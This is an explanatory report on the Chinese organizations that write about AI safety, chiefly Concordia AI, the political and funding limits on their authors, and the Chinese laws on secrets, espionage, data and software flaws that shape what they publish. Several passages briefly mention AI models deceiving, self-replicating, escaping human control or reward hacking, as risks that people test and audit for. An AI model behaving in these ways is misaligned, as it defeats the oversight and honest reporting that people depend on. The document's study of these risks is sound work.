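# Reading AI Safety Reports Written in China: Legal and Political Limits on Their Authors, and How to Allow for Them

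## Who reports on Chinese AI safety from inside China

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. China and the United States build most of the world's leading AI models, so governments, companies and researchers outside China want to know how Chinese developers and officials deal with these dangers. Most of the evidence is in Chinese, and much of what English-speaking readers know of it comes from organizations in mainland China. Their staff live under Chinese law and the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs.

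The most prominent of these organizations is Concordia AI, a social enterprise (a business with a declared social purpose) in Beijing. It focuses on frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control.

### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. He said in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he consulted for OpenAI around 2019 on the release of early language models, then returned to Beijing to work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a set of ethics principles. He said he founded Concordia "around that time". In 2023 the organization was still called Concordia Consulting, the name used in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post about its first large report. It now has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according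 to *Brian Tse*, a profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he is an affiliate.

Tse described three lines of work in the interview. Concordia's staff advise government bodies and join the committees that write national standards. They help AI companies and laboratories draw up safety frameworks. They also bring Chinese and foreign experts together and write for readers abroad. The English-language reports are part of this third line, but they draw on the domestic work. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) argued in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the domestic work puts Concordia "in a unique position to understand and analyze information" about the field. On the same page they disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and stated that no government or political group funds the organization. Concordia therefore takes part in Chinese AI policy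 as well as reporting on it, and discloses this to its readers.

Its main English product is the yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report, which surveys regulation, diplomacy, technical research, company practice and opinion. The first edition, published in October 2023, ran to about 160 pages. The second, a deck of 107 slides, came out in May 2024, and the third in 2025. The fourth was published on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, and covers the twelve months to June 2026.

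Between editions, readers can follow Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which reached its thirty-first regular issue on 29 October 2026. Recent issues covered new Chinese export controls on AI and the talks that followed the summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

Concordia produces its own measurements for the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its staff test models from several countries and publish the scores in Chinese and English. They launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of Cognitive Revolution, the platform plots capability against safety for 47 models. It covers five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

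### Who reads it

According to the 2024 report, Tse handed the first edition to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organizations on it. These included two Washington think tanks (the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies), Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Politico covered the report. The newsletter had only just over 700 subscribers at the time, but Concordia said they worked in AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the press.

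Concordia's audience has since moved closer to the centre of the industry. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did.

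The reports carry weight because they bear on a common argument in Washington, that restraining AI companies is pointless because China cares nothing for safety and will race ahead regardless. Tse's op-ed for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, argued directly against this. The facts in Concordia's reports may be sound, but anyone who uses them to settle the matter is relying on an organization that has publicly taken a side.

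### Other sources, by distance from the state

Institutes that belong to a ministry are the closest to the state. The best known in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which the industry ministry oversees. CAICT tests AI models and publishes research on their safety, which foreigners mostly read in translation, as in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the scholar Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. Such publications are useful evidence of official priorities. The Concordia newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* summarized one from a "major state-affiliated think tank" that acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because its authors thought it unlikely in the near term. State-affiliated institutes can evidently publish some unflattering results too. The same think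 tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

The next group is the state-backed laboratories, chiefly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both do technical research, and the Shanghai laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risk with Concordia. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines the tests that these two laboratories and CAICT run. Some check whether a model will explain how to make dangerous chemicals, much as a British or American tester would. Others check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image. The study notes that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear.

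China has no counterpart to America's small, privately funded AI safety nonprofits, and university professors do the equivalent work, Cognitive Revolution's host concluded after two weeks in the country in July 2026. Tsinghua University in Beijing matters most. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, leads its Institute for AI International Governance, and its College of AI opened a hub for safety research in July 2026. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai publishes commentary in English, such as *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). According to *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

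A university affiliation is a weaker sign of independence in China than in the West. Singer and his co-authors point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. The same arrangement gives professors influence, since leaders use them as advisers.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network spanning all these types, with members including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and institutes under the industry ministry. It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Those institutes test models, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear,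 and its telephone number and address are Tsinghua's. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. CnAISDA's publications are therefore good evidence of how China wishes to present itself abroad, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside Chinese companies.

The companies themselves have published little about safety. Only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis Thorbecke cites. That has begun to change. Tencent issued an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of frontier risks.

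Concordia says it is further from the state than the institutes and laboratories are, and its reports are not official positions. But it is still subject to Chinese law, and as a small company it may have less protection than a ministry's institute if an official takes offence.

### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse explain that safety is about protecting people from harm that AI systems cause, while security is about protecting AI systems from attack. Their report covers safety and mostly leaves out security and military weapons. Where a Chinese text could mean either, they translate it as "AI safety/security".

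Official use adds a further meaning, the protection of political order. Chinese regulators call this content security, which means keeping prohibited material, some of it political, out of the media and AI output. Singer and colleagues say this was the immediate priority when China began regulating AI-generated content. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess their services, and these assessments deal mainly with politically sensitive output. The party treats its own rule as part of national security, so a chatbot that questions that rule counts as a security failure, in the same category as one that helps a hacker.

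*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), by Alex Colville, describes standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main "safety and security risks". At the top are violations of "core socialist values", the party's official creed, such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and file a model with the regulator before they can legally launch it. A set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

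Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two replied with stock text about the government's efforts and named no programme. The third named some and praised government-sponsored ones. Colville put only a handful of questions to three products, so the results illustrate the standard but don't measure its effect.

The double meaning has led to disagreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of Carnegie saw it as a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objected that ten of the 17 had contributed to the standards just described, and that *anquan* in the pledge probably means what it means in the standards, where political security comes first.

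Other official texts make it hard to fully accept either reading. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng described a technical document that companies were following for their self-assessments. It advised them to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for any of these. The first edition of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, also from 2024, discussed AI becoming uncontrollable. Thorbecke reports that the third edition, from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control. Chinese officials use one word for both concerns, often in the same document. A reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation has to check which harms the text lists and which of them companies must test for.

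### The main authorities

Four official bodies come up again and again in writing on the subject.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and leads on the binding rules for AI, and companies deal with it weekly or even daily, by Cognitive Revolution's account.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, here the industry ministry, is responsible for the technology sector and oversees CAICT.
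- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and it also issues public warnings about AI, such as guidance on the popular AI agent OpenClaw that *AI Safety in China #26* describes.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes AI safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework.

The ministry's OpenClaw guidance warned that the software could spread misinformation, a worry that fits both the political and technical senses of *anquan*. The minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026, the same month China dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

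### The reader's problem

People inside China see things that outsiders miss. Cognitive Revolution's host attended the opening of Tsinghua's safety hub and afterwards could find no English-language coverage of it. The only published account was the university's own, in Chinese. Concordia's authors can read such announcements, and they know many of the people involved. Jason Zhou took a master's degree at Tsinghua and studied Chinese data and cybersecurity policy for an American business group in Beijing, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*. Kwan Yee Ng worked with a leading international relations scholar at Peking University, according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, an Oxford profile. Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Outsiders with good Chinese can do part of this work, but Singer and his co-authors drew on dozens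 of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and still could not establish how CnAISDA relates to the government.

An analyst in Washington whose writing offends the Ministry of State Security can expect, at worst, trouble over a visa, while Concordia's staff in Beijing could lose their access to officials, their business or, in a grave case, their liberty.

Cognitive Revolution's host drew some reassurance from Concordia's monitoring platform. Chinese models score lower on safety there than the best American ones, and Concordia publishes the scores openly, in both languages, without apparent difficulty. That is fair evidence that safety scores are a permitted subject, even when they embarrass Chinese companies. It is weak evidence about other subjects, because readers abroad can't see what Concordia decided to leave out.

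## How such an organization can legally exist and earn money

Most Chinese think tanks are part of the state. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specializes in China, reports that a 2022 directory lists 1,928 active think tanks, most of them research offices of party or government bodies or centres in public universities. A group that wants more distance from the state can register as a social organization, set up a centre inside a university, work as the local office of a foreign non-profit, or found a company. The choice largely determines who can close the group down and who may give it money, but the laws on secrets and data apply to all four legal forms.

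### Social organizations

A social organization, the nearest Chinese equivalent of a Western charity, is a non-profit body registered with the civil affairs authorities. It normally also needs a sponsor, either a government department that deals with its subject or, for policy research, the Federation of Social Science. Under rules that MERICS dates to 2017, the sponsor reviews a think tank's "ideological and political work", party building, staffing, seminars and contacts with foreigners. A group that loses its sponsor can also lose its registration.

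Officials can therefore discipline such a group quietly, without banning a report, because its sponsor can ask for changes first. The sponsor has good reason to ask, since it gains little from a bold report and may be held responsible for one.

In exchange, the group may accept donations if it spends them on its stated purpose and reports them to the sponsor. Foreign foundations can also give, but only in the ways that a separate law on overseas NGOs (non-governmental organizations) allows. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that since 2023 the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Non-official think tanks with this kind of registration often have to sell services to survive. MERICS found that they have the least direct influence on policy and that poor access to data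 can hold back their research.

### University centres

A centre inside a university usually needs no registration of its own, because it works under the university's legal identity. For example, an investment company paid for the founding of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing in 2013. Most of the institute's funding is still private, but the university's party committee supervises it. MERICS judges that the committee probably has little effect on daily management or the choice of topics, but the committee can veto activities and start party disciplinary proceedings.

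University think tanks often combine private endowments, government funds and contributions from the university's own foundation, according to Hayward's *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks* (2018), which draws on interviews and her three years as a researcher at a leading Beijing think tank. Government bureaus also offer think tanks a list of more than a hundred research topics to choose from. Researchers need permission to publish work on these commissioned topics openly, though they can pursue their own research separately. A university paper therefore may not contain everything its authors have written on the subject.

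Universities can form foreign partnerships more easily than the other types of organization can. Article 53 of the Overseas NGO Law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities to other regulations, and does the same for research institutes in natural science and engineering. This exception easily covers a joint technical paper on model safety, but not a policy project funded by a foreign foundation, because a foundation is neither a university nor a research institute.

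Most Chinese research on frontier AI safety comes from groups of this kind. Concordia's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes.

### Foreign non-profits and their grants

The Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 2017, covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profit bodies founded outside mainland China, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. They can work in the mainland either by opening a representative office, which needs an official sponsor and registers with the police, or by filing a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. A temporary activity may last up to a year. Its funding must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate accounts for it, as EconoTimes describes.

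A representative office has little independence. It must submit its plans to its sponsor each year, it can't raise donations in China, and the law bars it from "political activities" without defining them. Because it is a branch of a foreign organization, it is also awkwardly placed to advise Chinese regulators.

The law affects independent Chinese groups mainly by restricting foreign grants. A foreign non-profit that uses neither route can't finance work in the mainland, and Article 32 bars Chinese organizations and individuals from accepting its funding or commissions, so renaming a grant as a research contract doesn't solve the problem. Article 16 limits the Chinese partners for a temporary activity to state organs, "people's organizations" such as the official trade unions, public institutions and social organizations, which excludes companies. A foundation in California that wants to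 support safety research at a small company in Beijing therefore can't simply send it a grant, and the company can't serve as the Chinese partner for a temporary project.

### Companies

A company registers with the market regulator and needs no sponsor. It can exist without an outside body reviewing its seminars or research plans, which is probably the greatest freedom any of the four forms offers. It can also earn money abroad by advising foreign businesses. This is ordinary trade, and the Overseas NGO Law doesn't apply because the customer is not a non-profit.

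Some companies also get certified as social enterprises under a private or local scheme. The certificate shows clients and officials that the business has a social purpose. It doesn't make the company a different kind of legal person or let it receive foreign grants through the routes open to social organizations.

An organization registered as a company needs customers. In AI safety the obvious customers are AI developers, whose conduct an independent group would want to report on. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of meetings around the World AI Conference, adds that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority. If so, they will pay more readily for help in meeting the regulator's requirements, which are mainly about content, than for advice on loss of control. A group that depends on fees will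 have some incentive to work on what the regulator already requires, whatever its founders care about.

### The closure of Unirule

The Unirule Institute of Economics shows how much protection registering as a company gives when officials turn against a group. Five economics professors founded it in Beijing in 1993 to promote market reforms. It became one of China's best-known independent think tanks and, according to MERICS, regularly ranked as influential in the University of Pennsylvania's annual index. It ran part of its work through a consulting company, which gave it a legal basis that didn't depend on a sponsor.

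After Xi Jinping came to power the party's leaders turned against independent organizations in general. An internal directive known as Document Number 9 named "Western notions of civil society" among the ideas that threatened the party's rule. Unirule then lost its means of working one at a time:

- In January 2017 the internet authorities in Beijing closed its website and social media accounts.
- In July 2018 the firm that let its office to it had the door welded shut.
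- That autumn the authorities revoked the consulting company's business licence. Border officers also stopped its director, the economist Sheng Hong, from flying to a conference at Harvard, on grounds of national security.
- In August 2019 local officials declared the institute unregistered and unauthorized, and Unirule announced that it would close.

A company needs a licence, premises and a website, and the authorities could act against each through a different office without a court having to find that a particular paper broke the law. The company form had been attractive because it gave the institute independence, but this also meant the institute had no sponsor to speak for it when it lost its licence.

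Unirule is an imperfect guide to what might happen to an AI safety group. It spent a quarter of a century criticizing the state's role in the economy, and some of its founders were well-known liberals, whereas AI safety is a subject that China's leaders raise themselves. But anyone who runs a similar company in Beijing will know the case, which shows that a company with a good reputation at home and abroad can lose everything within about three years, and that the process can start well before the formal closure.

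### Concordia's income

Concordia is a company and has no sponsor of the kind a social organization has. Its 2024 report describes it as "a certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that works on AI safety and governance. The Bush China Foundation's speaker profile of Tse calls it a "startup".

In a page on conflicts of interest in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia denies government funding and any affiliation with a government or political group. It discloses consulting fees, which it calls a potential conflict, and says none of the paid work was related to producing the report.

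This is more than many think tanks disclose, but the page lists no clients or amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the fees come from one large AI developer or a dozen small firms. It also doesn't mention donations or foundation grants, or whether any of the companies is state-owned. A fee from a state-owned company would be state money in one sense, but Concordia could still truthfully say that no government funds it.

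The same report criticizes Chinese developers by name. It says that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures. It also says that Ant Group's claim to have nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff working on ethics was difficult to verify. Concordia was evidently not selling uniform praise, though the evidence would be stronger if readers knew whether either company was a client.

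The statement dates from May 2024. Concordia has published two more editions since, and a small consultancy's clients can change completely in two years, so the 2024 wording can't be relied on to describe Concordia's income in 2026.

### The chief executive's official posts

"Not affiliated" is a statement about the organization. Its chief executive has several personal ties to official and semi-official bodies. GovAI lists three current ones:

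- He is an AI governance adviser to the World AI Conference, which the Shanghai government organizes with national ministries.
- He is an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body whose secretariat is at CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. In 2024 Concordia described its role on the alliance's safety governance committee as that of deputy chief expert.
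- He serves as an expert on AI at the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the party-led umbrella body for the country's scientific societies.

He also sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. He previously belonged to the consultative network of the UN's advisory body on AI and advised the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit.

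None of the Chinese posts makes him an official, and an adviser's title may involve very little work, but such posts are still valuable to a company without a sponsor. Someone who sits on a committee hears which drafts are advancing, which companies object and what officials worry about. He also gets to know people who can explain to a suspicious colleague what Concordia is and why it talks to foreigners. When Unirule needed help, it had nobody in that position who could give it.

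The bodies that gave these posts can also take them away, and Concordia would then lose both the information and the contacts. This gives its authors a reason to be careful, apart from the law, especially when they criticize those bodies or use something Tse learned in a meeting that others who were there would recognize. There is some evidence that this caution has limits. The 2024 report mildly criticized the sort of body in which Concordia itself had a role, concluding that the new safety committees of several influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security and not with frontier risk.

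Hayward thinks Western observers make too much of independence. She points out that American and British think tanks also have to please donors and politicians, and that some cultivate political connections in private while advertising their independence. Several Chinese scholars told her that confidentiality lets them criticize freely. One had urged top leaders to rein in corruption within the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Saying so openly would have counted as a personal attack on the leadership.

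Her argument about influence is a good one, since an adviser with access may do more for AI safety in China than an outspoken critic without it. But her examples are discouraging for a reader abroad, because the frank advice stays private. If Concordia's staff work the same way, their published reports will be milder than what they tell officials, partly because of the positions that make them well informed. Whether this amounts to serving Beijing is a separate dispute.

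### What the Singapore office changes

Concordia's second office is in Singapore, where China's company regulators have no authority. A Singapore entity can sign contracts with foreign clients, keep money and records outside the mainland, and continue to exist if the Beijing company loses its licence. It can also employ people who don't live under Chinese law.

Singapore is also useful for meetings. AI Governance Exchange, another group that tries to connect Chinese and Western researchers, called the city a "neutral hub" in a 2025 funding appeal, explaining that many AI researchers can't travel directly between China and the United States. Legal form matters outside China too. At the time of the appeal, the group had not yet incorporated, and it needed to do so before it could apply for many grants.

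How much the office helps with foreign money depends on its legal form, which Tse's GovAI profile doesn't include. If it is a company, it can pay the Beijing company for services as any business would. If it is a non-profit, the Overseas NGO Law treats it as a foreign organization, so it must set up a representative office or file a temporary activity before it can fund work in the mainland. Either way, it can't lawfully channel money for a foreign foundation that has skipped those steps, since the law also forbids Chinese recipients to act as disguised agents for such a foundation.

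Authors who stay in Beijing benefit least from the Singapore office. In April 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI listed Tse under China and described Concordia as Beijing-based. A Singapore address on a report's cover gives no legal protection to a writer who lives in Beijing, because the police there can summon the writer whoever the publisher is. A colleague who has moved to Singapore still has to consider the risk to staff in Beijing. Moving Concordia's authors abroad would make more difference, but they would then be further from the officials and companies they write about.

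### Money for independent work in 2026

Chinese research on AI safety is growing, mostly inside established institutions. Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one paper in ten. These figures count publications and are little evidence of who could make a living outside a university or laboratory.

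Nick Corvino thinks hardly anyone can earn money from independent AI safety work in China. He is a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment with a master's degree in China studies from Peking University (Carnegie, *Nick Corvino*). In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes summarizes, he wrote that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". They have little philanthropic funding and few full-time jobs open to them. Corvino argues that the funding structure and non-profit rules push people towards established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on finding customers.

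No public data confirm or refute his claim. The nearest data come from *Giving China 2024*, a study from Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data. It estimates that Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received gifts worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, just under 10%, but the study has no category for AI safety. China has plenty of charitable money, but an AI safety group would mostly have to ask businesses for it, and those most interested in the subject are the ones the group would be watching.

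One small group publicly asked for investments and donations in November 2026. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) wrote that talent and resources for AI safety are "sorely lacking in China". They run a large online community and courses whose students often work at AI companies. They now want to place staff inside Chinese laboratories to find faults in training tasks that let a model earn a high score without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking, and to publish regular reports on what they find. Their plan combines the same roles as Concordia's work. The laboratories would have to let them in, and could presumably ask them to leave after an unwelcome report.

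The companies have begun to spend more on their own staff. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a team for "Alignment & Preparedness" and began a worldwide search for ten researchers. Ten is a lot by local standards, since CMLKevin and Sun's rough estimate is that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

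Prominent Chinese experts had asked for much more. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that by May 2024 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the Tsinghua dean Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had all said AI companies should devote a minimum share of staff or funding to safety, between 10% and 20%. A draft AI law from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggested tax credits for developers that spend on safety and governance. Proposals like these would mainly add safety researchers to company payrolls, and a researcher at ByteDance can't publish a critical report on ByteDance without the company's permission.

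## What Chinese law forbids a report to contain

An analyst outside the AI companies can criticize them without an employer's consent, but still has to obey the state's rules on information. Chinese laws on secrets, spying, data, software flaws, surveys and online speech can each apply to part of a report sent abroad, and no single law covers such reports. Few of these laws mention AI, and the legislature has revised three of the most important since 2023. How they apply to an AI safety report depends mainly on whether an official body has already published the information and on who will receive it.

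### State secrets

The legislature last revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, and the new text took effect on 1 May that year. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026, still lists the 2024 text as the latest version. Article 2 defines state secrets as "matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests", in the English translation by LexisNexis China, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Officials must have classified these matters by legal procedure, and for a set time only a limited group may know them.

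The Chinese wording is broader than this translation. In the text printed in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the matters need only "concern" (关系) national security and interests. Article 13 lists the fields in which secrets can arise, including major policy decisions, defence, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology, and the national secrecy administration can add others. AI policy touches most of these. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original definition, so the breadth isn't new.

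The classification procedure gives authors some protection. Only bodies with the right authority may classify something, and Article 22 requires them to mark the documents. Secrecy normally lasts no more than 30 years at the highest level and ten at the lowest. Article 20 is especially useful for anyone who writes about policy. If an official body kept a matter secret while deciding on it, formal publication ends the secrecy, so anyone may translate a draft regulation once it is published, even if it was secret before.

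But an outsider can't always find out in advance what is secret. Article 15 requires officials to publish the detailed scope of secrets only "within the relevant scope", which needn't include the public. *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (China Justice Observer, 2024) reports that an implementing regulation in force since September 2024 requires bodies with classification powers to list their secret matters, but such lists mainly help their own staff. Under Article 25, state bodies and organizations that handle secrets can ask the secrecy administration to settle a doubtful case. The article doesn't give private consultancies a similar option. When investigators suspect a leak, the national or provincial secrecy department decides under Article 53 whether the material was secret, so an author may get an official answer only after publication.

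An author can also break the law without publishing anything. Article 28 forbids people to obtain or hold secret documents illegally, or to take or send them out of the country without approval. Article 29 forbids illegally copying or storing state secrets, sending them over the internet without protection, or mentioning them in private conversation. The law's own penalties, under Article 57, are mostly workplace discipline and confiscation of profits, which suit officials better than independent authors. Article 62 leaves crimes to the criminal courts.

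Article 36 covers data that are harmless separately but sensitive together. It requires the secrecy departments to guard against leaks caused by gathering and linking data, and requires official bodies to protect data that become state secrets once combined. It doesn't forbid a private person to compile public records, but it does put into law the idea that public facts can become a secret when combined.

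The 2024 revision also introduced work secrets. Article 64 defines these as matters that an official body produces or obtains in its work and that are not state secrets, but whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". The earlier draft had described the harm more narrowly, as obstruction of the body's normal work or damage to national security or the public interest. The final text is vaguer and leaves the details to separate rules. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept binds mainly government staff. Article 64 supports this reading, because it addresses the bodies that hold the information. An outside author still has to consider any official who passed on the information, because that official is clearly bound.

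### Espionage without a spy agency

The Counterespionage Law, revised in April 2023 with effect from 1 July, covers far more than work for a foreign intelligence service. Article 4(3) applies to overseas institutions, organizations and individuals, anyone they instigate or fund, and Chinese organizations or individuals who collude with them. They commit espionage if they steal, spy out, illegally purchase or illegally provide state secrets or intelligence. The 2023 revision added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" (China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023, on the legislature's website).

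A foreign think tank that pays a Beijing analyst for a report would count as an overseas organization that funds someone, but the payment alone is not espionage. The analyst must also steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide something, and reading a ministry's website is none of these. Providing a state secret is illegal because another law protects it, but Article 4 doesn't explain what makes it illegal to provide an unclassified document "related to national security or interests", and none of the law's 71 articles defines that phrase.

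The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center concluded in a notice to American companies that, because of these ambiguities, any document or data could be considered relevant (NCSC, 2023). It listed journalists, academics and researchers among those who might face legal risk. As an American counterintelligence agency, it has its own reasons to issue such warnings, but the law's text supports its conclusion. Article 38 has the secrecy departments decide whether something is a state secret or intelligence. It provides no such check for the broader category of other documents.

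If the conduct is too minor to be a crime, the state security authorities can detain a person for up to 15 days and impose a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the person earned more than that from it. They can fine an organization up to 500,000 yuan. Under Article 54 in China Daily's text, they can also advise the responsible department to suspend an organization's business or revoke its licence or registration. Revocation could end the legal existence of a company like Concordia. State security officers also investigate the criminal cases, according to *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, so the same agency can treat an incident as a minor offence or as a serious crime.

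### Crimes that carry prison terms

The heaviest penalties are in the Criminal Law. Article 111 makes it a crime to steal, obtain by spying, buy or unlawfully supply state secrets or intelligence for an organization or person abroad. The sentence is normally five to ten years, but up to five in minor cases and up to life in especially serious ones.

"Intelligence" is the more worrying term for a researcher. The Supreme People's Court interpreted it in 2001 as matters that concern national security and interests and that the authorities have not yet published, or that regulations say should not be public. These matters need not be classified. Under the same interpretation, even if a document has no secrecy mark, someone who supplies it abroad can be guilty of supplying state secrets if they knew, or should have known, that its contents concerned national security and interests.

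Article 105 makes it a crime to incite others to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, including by spreading rumours or slander. The sentence is up to five years, or more for ringleaders and major offenders. A report that calls China's model testing weak, or criticises regulators for caring more about content than about loss of control, is far from incitement. A chapter that presented the party's control of AI as a danger in itself, and argued that citizens should resist it, would be much closer. The sample chatbot questions that treat human rights advocacy as a threat show how broadly officials can interpret the idea of subversion, though they don't define the crime.

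Since March 2021, the Criminal Law has also made it an offence to supply trade secrets (commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential) to organizations or people abroad. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. For a report on AI laboratories, this offence may matter as much as the law on state secrets.

### Important data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires a government security assessment before anyone sends important data abroad. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so even a paragraph of a report technically counts. Whether data are "important" depends on the harm they could cause. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), the network data regulations in force since 1 January 2025, grades data in Article 5 by their economic and social importance and by the damage that a leak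 or misuse could cause to national security, the public interest, or the rights of people and organizations.

The Cybersecurity Law adds a stricter rule for operators of critical infrastructure such as power, telecommunications and finance. Under Article 39, they must store important data in China and pass an assessment before sending any abroad. Older guides cite this rule as Article 37 because the legislature amended and renumbered the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), from CSET at Georgetown University, translates the current text.

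An organization that illegally exports important data can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its business licence, and the people responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The risk is small for most reports, because the 2025 regulations exempt an organization from seeking an export assessment if no authority has told it that it holds important data and no published notice covers the data. Ordinary text about policy, published papers and test scores should be safe under this rule. The risk is greater with raw material that a company or ministry hands over, such as detailed records of attacks on a power grid's AI system. An author who summarizes such material for foreign readers has to ask whether its owner had been told to keep it in China.

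### Flaws in software

In July 2021, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The rules took effect on 1 September 2021, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list them in *Cybersecurity 2026* as part of the current legal framework.

Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarize the duties of people and organizations that find, collect or publish such flaws. They may not:

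- publish a flaw before the maker of the product has dealt with it, unless they assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry and public security ministries, which then handle publication;
- publish details of flaws in networks or systems that operators are currently using;
- exaggerate the danger deliberately, or release tools made for exploiting the flaw;
- publish flaws during major national events without the Ministry of Public Security's approval;
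- give undisclosed details to any organization or person abroad, except the maker of the product.

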